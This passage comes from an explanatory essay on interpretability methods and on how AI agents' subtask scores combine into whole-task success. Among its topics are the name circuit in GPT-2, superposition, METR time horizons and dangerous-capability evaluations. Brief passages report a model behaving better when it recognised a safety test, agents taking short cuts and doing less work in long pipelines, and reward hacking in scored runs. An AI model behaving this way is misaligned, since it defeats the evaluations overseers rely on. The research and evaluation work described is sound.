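should be small. There were far too many sets to try them all. For random sets and for whole groups of heads the gap was small, but when the team searched for the worst sets they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire preference for "Mary".

The third test, minimality, checks that every head in the circuit contributes. All of them passed: once the team had removed a suitable set of other heads, removing the head being tested changed the result by at least 1% of the full logit difference. The team also tried a cruder circuit with fewer heads. It was about as faithful as the full one, but removing random heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

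The circuit accounts for 87% of the model's preference for one name over another, measured on sentences from 15 templates. The experiments left the MLP layers running, and with every MLP layer after the first removed, the model could not do the task at all. Replacing a head's output with its average also preserves whatever the sentences have in common, so the circuit doesn't explain why the model expects a name next. The model prefers "Mary" to "John" 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy on the task at about 80%, probably because it also counts other words as errors.

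### When the prompt changes

Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to correctly predict a weakness in the whole model. If the model works by suppressing the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. They tested this by mentioning Mary a second time, in a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day", just before John hands something over. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead did no harm.

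Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit alone on such sentences. They expected it to fail, since a procedure that discards repeated names has nothing left to choose. These are the logit differences, with John mentioned twice each time:

| Mentions of Mary | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
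|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the whole model because of how the test works. In the original sentences only "John" repeats, so the circuit includes a path into the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but none from a second "Mary". Running the circuit alone cuts every path outside it, so these heads can detect only the repeated "John", and the later heads always avoid that name. In the whole model, several of the duplicate-token heads respond about equally to both repeated names.

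Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuit again on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads, with ten extra connections for each extra "Mary", and these enlarged circuits reproduced a little under 80% of the model's preference. But the explanation of how the heads work together had to change. It now includes a tie-breaker, a head that favours whichever name came first, which they could not have found using the original sentences.

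### Components that cover for each other

When Wang and colleagues removed all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. They suspected that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one layer at a time. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two together offset about 70%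 of the loss from removing the layer.

A small example shows how this misleads. Suppose four components add to or subtract from the score of the right answer. B is a backup for A, and D holds the score down:

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 10 | 2 | 4 | −3 | 13 |
| A removed | 0 | 7 | 4 | −1 | 10 |
| B removed | 10 | 0 | 4 | −3 | 11 |
| C removed | 10 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 9 |
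| A and B removed | 0 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

Removing A takes away 10 points, but B and D restore 7, so the net loss is 3. Removing C loses 4 points, so ablation makes C look more important than A, although A contributes more than twice as much in the intact network. The effects also aren't additive, since removing A alone loses 3 points and removing B alone loses 2, but removing both loses 10. This violates Wimsatt's condition that parts must not boost or suppress one another.

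Both figures for A are correct. The 3 measures what happens if A fails, while the 10 measures how much the network normally relies on it. Because ablation is such a common test of importance, it is easy to measure the first and mistakenly report it as the second.

Components also counteract each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to a model's running total of information. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so if two contributions are the same size, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It was absent at the start of training and grew stronger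 during training, so the model's design alone doesn't explain it.

A researcher who reads one layer's output may describe information that the next layer deletes. The best-studied circuit in any language model is in GPT-2, one of the two model families without this pattern. GPT-2 is therefore unusual in a way that makes its circuits easier to read.

### Features that share neurons

The components described so far each do one job at a time, even if other components could take it over, but many components do several. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as French text or an angry tone. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) says superposition occurs when a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

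Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Suppose they have to represent three features, each of which sets the neurons to these values:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Sport | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Anger | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by its number in that feature's row and adds the results. If the text is only about sport, sport scores 1 and the other two features score −0.5. A rectifier like the retina's sets the negative scores to zero, so the network has fitted three features into two neurons.

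This works well only while the features rarely occur together. In an angry article about sport, the values add up to −1 on neuron 1 and 0 on neuron 2. Sport and anger each score only 0.5, and neuron 2 is inactive even though both features that use it are present.

Because of superposition, researchers can't interpret a model's neurons one at a time. Neuron 1 has the same value for sport as for anger, so its value alone can't distinguish them. French text produces its highest value, but calling it the French neuron would be misleading, because removing it also weakens the sport and anger features. Removing neuron 2 leaves French intact but makes sport and anger identical.

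The usual remedy is to train a second network that represents the neurons' activity as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. This often produces features that people can recognise, but the combination never matches the original activity exactly.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Even a perfect match wouldn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit inside the network and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, they found 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) that were consistent with the neurons' activity, or more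 than 45,000 in total.

Most of these explanations are incompatible. For example, a network could compute the function as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the right output for every input, but they predict different results if someone tampers with the network. If the gate for "both" gets stuck at 0, the first method wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, while the second has no such gate.

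The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network whose values behaved like an algorithm's intermediate steps, even when values from other inputs were swapped in. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places. In further experiments, widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

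The count of 85 circuits somewhat overstates the problem, because a circuit only had to be faithful to be counted. Wang's completeness test would exclude any circuit that left out a route the network uses. But it wouldn't determine how to interpret the neurons, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one interpretation either.

This problem may be less severe in large models. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity. The team accepts that its networks are very different from language models, but thinks that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

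They also consider a less strict reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, even if other explanations would do so equally well. That seems right as long as people test the explanation under the conditions in which they will rely on it. Nobody could have told the first version of the name circuit from the enlarged one by testing them only on the original sentences about Mary and John.

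### Tracing one answer at a time

Anthropic developed attribution graphs to try to trace the steps a model takes to produce a single answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that adds numbers by two paths at once. Because the model represents concepts in superposition across its neurons, they trained a replacement for its MLP layers with 30 million features. A graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how strongly each affected later ones, from the input words to the output.

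The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the longer path, the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

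Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, they say, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and their published examples are a biased sample of successes. The quarter therefore measures how often the method works, and the share of the model's behaviour that anyone has explained must be far smaller.

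The substitute also misses some of the original model's activity, so on each prompt the team fills the gap with error terms that nobody can interpret. Without these corrections, the substitute is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest substitute for a small 18-layer model on prompts that the model answered correctly but without high confidence, and the substitute chose the same next token as the model only half the time. The full graphs are too big to read, so the team prunes them, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

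The most serious omission is how the model computes attention. The substitute copies the original model's attention patterns and keeps them fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. In the name circuit, the decisive step is when the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. A graph of this kind would show "Mary" reaching the output but not why "John" did not.

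### Whether to aim for a complete account

Researchers disagree about what to do with methods that give only partial explanations. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the network that adds on a circle, also leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which in late 2025 gave up trying to reverse engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's reasons, including several of the difficulties above. Superposition persists, re-describing the network's activity still leaves a large error that shows no sign of going away, and self-repair distorts the results of ablation. Modern systems also reason at length and use tools, so a single step of the network explains less of what they do.

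The team now picks problems that matter for safety and judges methods by whether they help. Its favourite example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misbehaviour in safety tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with that recognition. When they subtracted it, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need a theory of the rest of the model because they observed the whole model's behaviour directly.

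Days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that behaviour alone may not distinguish a trustworthy model from a scheming one, but a detailed view of the mechanism could. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

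Gao also points to progress since the name circuit, which has more than two dozen heads, each with 64 channels, and ignores the MLP layers. OpenAI has since explained similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Its ablations are also a harder test, because they use averages over all the training text instead of over similar sentences. But these circuits come from models that OpenAI specially trained to have few connections, as its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes. Gao expects the technique to extend to existing models, but models built to be readable may not be typical of the rest.

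One commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal makes sense. The commenter said that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else that could overturn the answer, which is too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher objected to the pragmatic approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

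The pragmatists have the better case for now, since their methods already work on large models, while complete accounts exist only for very small ones. But their methods are best at finding something that is present, such as a model's awareness that it is being tested. A partial account is not enough to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because that claim covers every part of the model.

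The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has tested how close researchers are to a complete account of a network. It trained tiny networks on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts a network as understood only if researchers can work out its accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by running it on random examples. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* reported that the largest network its researchers more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

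The next model ARC had worked on seriously has 432 parameters and 16 neurons. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do and used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the trained one. But it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in its own design, and the other 11 are mostly too interconnected to separate. ARC has published the network as a challenge to other researchers.

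## From subtask success to whole-task success

A job splits into steps more readily than a neural network splits into neurons, and testers can score each step on its own. Getting from those scores to the chance of finishing the job takes a composition rule, and the simplest one is multiplication. If the agent needs every one of n steps, and success on one step doesn't change the odds on the next, then

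P(whole job) = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, chance of finishing ten steps. For a hundred steps, the chance is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. A single weak step also limits success on the whole task. If the agent has a 99% chance of getting each of nine steps right but only a 10% chance on the tenth, it has about a 9% chance of finishing all ten.

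### Repairs and correlated errors

The rule assumes that any error ruins the whole task, but agents often run their code, read the error message and try again. Suppose an agent catches and repairs four in five of its errors. Then only 1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the chance of completing all 100 steps is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, some sixty times the original figure. A test of single steps usually can't measure the repair rate, because each item ends when the agent answers.

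The rule also assumes that errors are independent. In practice they cluster, because some tasks suit an agent and others don't. Suppose the agent gets 99.9% of steps right in half of all tasks and 90.1% in the other half. It still averages 95%, but the chance of a perfect run is very different:

| | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 95% per step | 60% | 0.6% |
| The same, with four in five errors repaired | 90% | 37% |
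| Half the tasks at 99.9% per step, half at 90.1% | 67% | 45% |
| One task in twenty fails at every step, the rest never fail | 95% | 95% |

For a given average, differences between tasks can only raise the overall success rate, because when errors are concentrated in some tasks, more of the others have none. The multiplication rule then underestimates the overall rate. Someone who knows only the 95% average can't tell which row applies, and for a hundred steps the success rates in the rows range from 0.6% to 95%.

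### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, avoids multiplying by giving agents whole tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure, which works like this:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeeded.
2. The agent attempts each task, usually six times.
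3. METR fits a curve for the agent's probability of success, p, on a task that takes people t minutes: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> t.
4. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half, so log<sub>2</sub> t = α / β.

The horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Stringing short tasks together also does not make a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the last problem does not depend on the first.

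GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. According to Ajeya Cotra of METR, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and two and a half months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that last figure. The interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR (2026) had noted this shortage in January, when it enlarged the suite, and by May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

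On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new report with longer tasks. According to a summary of the press coverage, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a factor of ten per year. In January, Cotra had calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and had raised the forecast to 24 because progress seemed to be speeding up, but both numbers were too low.

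The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human times as exact, although some tasks had few or no successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes this uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

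### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Someone who knows an agent's 50% horizon may want to know how long a task it can do with 99% reliability. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then halves with each additional horizon, h:

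P(success on a task of length t) = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

This is the multiplication rule with each minute as a step. For GPT-5, whose horizon is 137 minutes, this implies a 0.5% chance of failing for good in each minute. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to 3 hours 13 minutes, 90% reliable on tasks of up to an hour and a half, and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to nine minutes.

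Ord found that this fit METR's first results reasonably well, using one number per agent instead of the two in METR's original curve. If it holds, a tester who knows an agent's horizon at one reliability level can calculate it at any other. Ord also noticed that people's success rate in the same data fell more slowly with task length than it would at a constant failure rate, perhaps because people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

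The agents' own figures don't fit very well either. The 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's values for GPT-5 and an earlier OpenAI model, o3:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

The agents failed on short tasks more often than their results on long ones would suggest. Extrapolating from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes at a constant failure rate would have predicted a 50% horizon of 78 minutes, a little over half the reported value.

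Differences between tasks probably explain much of this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, all six runs would succeed on only one task in 64. After an hour, most of the runs still on course involve tasks that are easy for the agent, so the failure rate can fall as tasks get longer without any agent becoming more careful.

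This pattern also limits how much retries can help. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would almost always include at least one success. But if an agent always fails the same third of the tasks, retries can't raise its success rate above two thirds.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found another departure from a constant failure rate. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing difficulty to rise with human completion time along almost any curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. At a constant failure rate, a 30-minute task offers fifteen times as many chances to fail as a 2-minute one, but these systems found it hardly any harder. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours,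 although both are tenfold increases.

The failure rate can also rise within a single run. Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model has a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it looks up the words it is given and adds their numbers to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on the first turn became less accurate as the run went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers put more wrong answers into the earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on the next one. This effect also appeared in larger models, but not in models that reasoned step by step before each answer.

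An agent that has made one error is less likely to do the rest of the work properly. This lowers the chance of success only if mistakes can be repaired, because when a single mistake ruins the job, the run has already failed.

Sinha and colleagues also point out that a small improvement in accuracy per step lets an agent complete much longer tasks. At a constant per-step accuracy p, an agent has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The last two agents would look the same on a test of single steps.

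The constant-rate model is a fair first guess for tasks near the 50% horizon, but it is risky to use far from there. For the agent with a ten-hour horizon, it gives a 99% horizon of nine minutes, while METR's curve, with the slope implied by GPT-5's two values, gives about two minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short.

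### Measuring the parts and the whole together

The best evidence on composition comes from experiments that test the same system on the parts and on the whole. In an early example, *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press and colleagues asked models questions that combine two facts, such as who was US president in the year Marie Curie died. When models in the GPT-3 family answered both halves correctly, they still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time, and this rate was no lower for bigger models.

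That result is now mostly out of date. Press and colleagues found that the gap narrowed when a model first wrote out and answered the intermediate question, which today's reasoning models do without prompting. Models have also improved when they have to answer immediately. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions this way.

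Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on AI agents and concluded that skill at subtasks doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole task. One of their examples is a travel-planning test on which GPT-4 produced a fully valid itinerary 0.6% of the time, though it met individual requirements far more often. But occasional failures on individual requirements can be enough to produce a low score on the whole. A planner that meets each of 20 independent requirements 80% of the time will meet all of them about 1% of the time. To show that combining the subtasks causes additional failures, researchers have to predict the whole-task success rate from the subtask rates and find that the system does worse than predicted.

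In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) did this with eight models and a simulated set of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

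The team first gave each model the subtask alone, asking for the height of one block, and recorded its errors. Then they simulated the whole task. They took the true heights, added errors drawn from the model's own record, picked the two blocks that now looked tallest and noted the height of that tower. The average over 10,000 simulations is what the model would achieve if it measured as well during the whole task as it did in the subtask. They scored the actual result between that prediction and random choice:

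score = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

A score of 1 means that a model does the whole task as well as its performance on the subtasks implies. All eight models averaged below 1 on the tower task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were close enough that chance could explain the difference. The logs show that every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task, which explains why most of them fell short. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more.

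Taking too few measurements like this leads to more errors. Suppose two blocks are 8 and 7.5 centimetres tall. With one measurement of each, a model will rank them wrongly about 32% of the time, which falls to about 3% with 16 measurements of each.

Other skills carried over to a larger task. When models had to plan two towers of similar height and then build them despite random disruptions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their subtask results predicted, but GPT-4o did not. It was almost perfect at building a configuration on request, but no better than the others when it also had to plan the configuration. The models also fell short on the task that combined measuring, planning and building.

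The composition rule in this experiment was sound because the simulation reproduced how the subtasks fit together, but the typicality assumption failed. A model's performance when measuring a block is its only task isn't typical of its performance when measuring is one step in a larger task. All eight models are now old and the setting was a toy one, but anyone who tested only the subtasks would miss the effect.

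Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, provide a direct check of the multiplication rule. They put 20 models in a simulated house, where the models saw only a camera image and received no confirmation that an action had worked. Some tasks tested a single skill, such as finding an object, walking up to one or clicking on the right one. Others combined them. For four of the models, the table compares the products of the single-skill scores with the measured results:

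| Model | Approach and operate: product | Measured | Search, approach and operate: product | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 62% | 35% | 26% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 50% | 54% | 23% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 46% | 31% | 23% | 7% |

Chen and colleagues give full scores for ten models. With two skills, seven did better than the product, but with three, all ten did worse. The comparison is rough, since clicking on an object only stands in for operating it, and the combined tasks allowed more moves, which gave the models time to recover from a wrong turn. Even so, for most models the rule was wrong in opposite directions on two tasks that differ by one skill.

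The study also showed the importance of detecting that the job is done, a step most lists of subtasks leave out. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each put the house into the right state in 40% of episodes. Doubao reported that the job was done in nearly all of those episodes, for an overall success rate of 37%. InternVL often continued until it ran out of moves, and its overall success rate was 17%.

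### Where a pipeline breaks

In the most informative of these experiments, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an analysis that biologists had already carried out (*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*). The raw data were videos of walking flies. In some of the flies, light switched on particular neurons, and the question was whether this changed how long their feet stayed on the ground. The analysis has seven stages, from tracking the flies to the final statistics, and each might take an expert hours to months to program.

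Four combinations of agent software and model each attempted every stage separately, three times. A trial passed if its results were about as good as the scientists'. Nearly all trials passed on computing features of the flies' behaviour and on recognising when a fly was walking, but none of the 12 passed on tracking the flies' bodies.

Two of the four setups then tried the entire pipeline, either with the instructions for every stage or with only a description of the goal. The final stage failed in all 12 of these trials. Multiplication predicts this, since one stage had never succeeded. To find out whether tracking was really to blame, Horstmann and colleagues replaced the agents' tracking data with correct data and ran the later stages again. Then they supplied correct inputs for the final stage from everything before it. The table gives the number of trials that passed the final stage,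 with the average score in brackets (1 is a pass):

| | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final stage attempted alone | 3 of 3 (1.00) | 1 of 3 (0.73) |
| Whole pipeline, only the goal described | 0 of 3 (0.47) | 0 of 3 (0.23) |
| Whole pipeline, instructions for every stage | 0 of 3 (0.47) | 0 of 3 (0.30) |
| The same, with correct tracking supplied | 0 of 3 (0.53) | 0 of 3 (0.33) |
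| The same, with all correct inputs supplied | 2 of 3 (0.93) | 1 of 3 (0.83) |

Correct tracking data barely helped, so tracking wasn't the only bottleneck, though it had looked like the main one. Correct inputs for the last stage brought the scores nearly back to what the agents achieved when they attempted that stage alone, so most of the problems came from the stages between tracking and the last one.

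The agents did worse at some of those stages even without receiving any bad data. Locating points on the flies' bodies, such as the tips of the legs, is tested independently of earlier results. Both agents mostly passed it as a separate task, but as part of the pipeline Claude Code passed once in three trials and Codex never did. Nearly half of the agents' trained models for this stage and for recognising walking were in the wrong format, although the instructions hadn't changed. The agents also took short cuts, such as training their networks for less time. Like the models that stopped measuring blocks, they did less work on each part when there was more to do.

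Each row has only three trials, so the difference between 3 of 3 and 2 of 3 isn't meaningful. The study also covers a single pipeline. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well finish the pipeline, but supplying correct intermediate results, as Horstmann and colleagues did, works for any model. An end-to-end test would have shown only that the agents failed, and the stage tests alone would have pointed to tracking.

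Repair rates in the study varied so much because the agents had better feedback on some tasks than on others. When locating body points, they had labelled examples and a score to improve. Every trial with more than one attempt ended better than it began, and in 9 of 11 the agents submitted their best version. When tracking, they had no score and had to judge the results by looking. They often drew the tracks over the video but failed to see that the tracks were wrong, and in 4 of 8 trials they submitted something worse than their first attempt. An assumption like "four in five errors repaired" is plausible for locating body points but far too generous for tracking.

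METR's newest results show a similar divide. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A time horizon of a working week on automatically scored tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do a week of work that someone has to judge.

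### Milestones and other routes

Testers of dangerous capabilities have a particular reason to estimate whole-task success from subtasks. If a model succeeds at something harmful once in several thousand attempts, a hundred trials will probably include no successes, but the risk could still matter when many copies are running.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to estimate such small probabilities in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided long tasks into milestones. If an agent failed to reach one, they put the task into the state that success would have produced and let the agent continue. Multiplying the success rates for the milestones gives an estimate for the whole task. With five milestones at 20% each, the estimate is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. A tester can get this estimate from perhaps a hundred short trials, instead of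 running the whole task thousands of times to see one success.

Multiplying the rates is valid even if the milestones aren't independent, as long as each rate is the chance of reaching a milestone from the states the agent is actually in after reaching the previous one. But testers may start the agent from a tidier state than any it would have produced itself, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate can also be too low, because an agent might finish the task without passing through the chosen milestones.

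In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark and colleagues (2024) compared such estimates with the success rates of complete runs. For many realistic tasks, the milestone method underestimated the success rate. A second method from the DeepMind work did worse. The agent proposes several actions at each step, a human expert picks the best, and the tester lowers the estimated success rate to account for the help. If the expert chooses among eight options ten times, the tester divides by 8<sup>10</sup>, or about a billion. That discount is only right if every rejected option would have led to failure, and often several would have worked.

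So estimates from parts can be too high or too low. The agents in the fly pipeline did worse than their results on separate stages suggested, and the agents in Højmark's tests did better than their milestone results suggested. The direction of the error depends partly on how many ways there are to complete the task. The fly analysis needed accurate results at nearly every stage. When agents were free to choose their own stages, they merged or skipped several, and the most drastic simplification got the lowest score.

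When an agent has real alternatives, failing one subtask may barely lower its chance of completing the whole task. Suppose it can never complete a certain step but has another route that works 40% of the time. Multiplying the success rates along the planned route gives zero, but the agent can still succeed 40% of the time. If k independent routes each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so three routes at 30% give 66%. The same thing happens inside GPT-2, where removing the main components for choosing a name hardly changed the output because backup heads compensated.

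This is the more dangerous mistake when testing whether a system is safe. An evaluator who stops after finding that a model can't do one step that looks necessary has ruled out only one way of doing the task. Evaluators can find other ways by having the model attempt the whole task, though some apparent successes won't be genuine. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs by hand for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the scoring program to accept work it hasn't done, and correct the scores before fitting the curve.

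## From benchmark scores to real work

Testing models on whole jobs is slow and expensive, because somebody has to set up the work and somebody competent has to judge the result. Benchmarks are much cheaper. Models that do well on one usually do well on the others, which is a good statistical argument for trusting benchmarks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank in mathematics is a decent guide to its rank in programming.

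### One factor behind many scores

Factor analysis estimates how many separate abilities it takes to account for a table of scores. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century, after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A simple version looks for the weighted average of the tests that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If 12 tests had nothing in common, the best average would capture only a twelfth of the variation, or 8%. If they all spaced the models identically, it would capture 100%. In between, when every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the share is

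share = (1 + (k − 1) r) / k

Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations of leading models on 12 benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?*. The average correlation was 0.79. The formula gives a share of 81% for that correlation, close to the measured 79.4%. The large share is therefore mostly the average correlation in another form and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

This version is called principal component analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that factor analysis first sets aside variation specific to one test, such as that caused by odd wording or a required output format. Both methods find one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first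 component explains 90%, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this finding into a single score for each model, using results from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

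The number *a* sets how steep the curve is. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Even if an old model and a new one never took the same test, they can be compared through other models that took both of their tests.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the scores this index predicts match the actual scores very well. "Claudiness" refers to the main pattern the index doesn't explain, which Epoch AI associates with Anthropic's Claude models.

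Predicting scores left out of an analysis is a harder test than summarising the scores it used. Zhu's set included four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or jobs done with software tools. Zhu hid the scores on one of these and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variation, which makes the typical error about half what it would be from guessing the mean score for every model. Using three factors instead of one average raised the share of variation accounted for slightly, to 81%.

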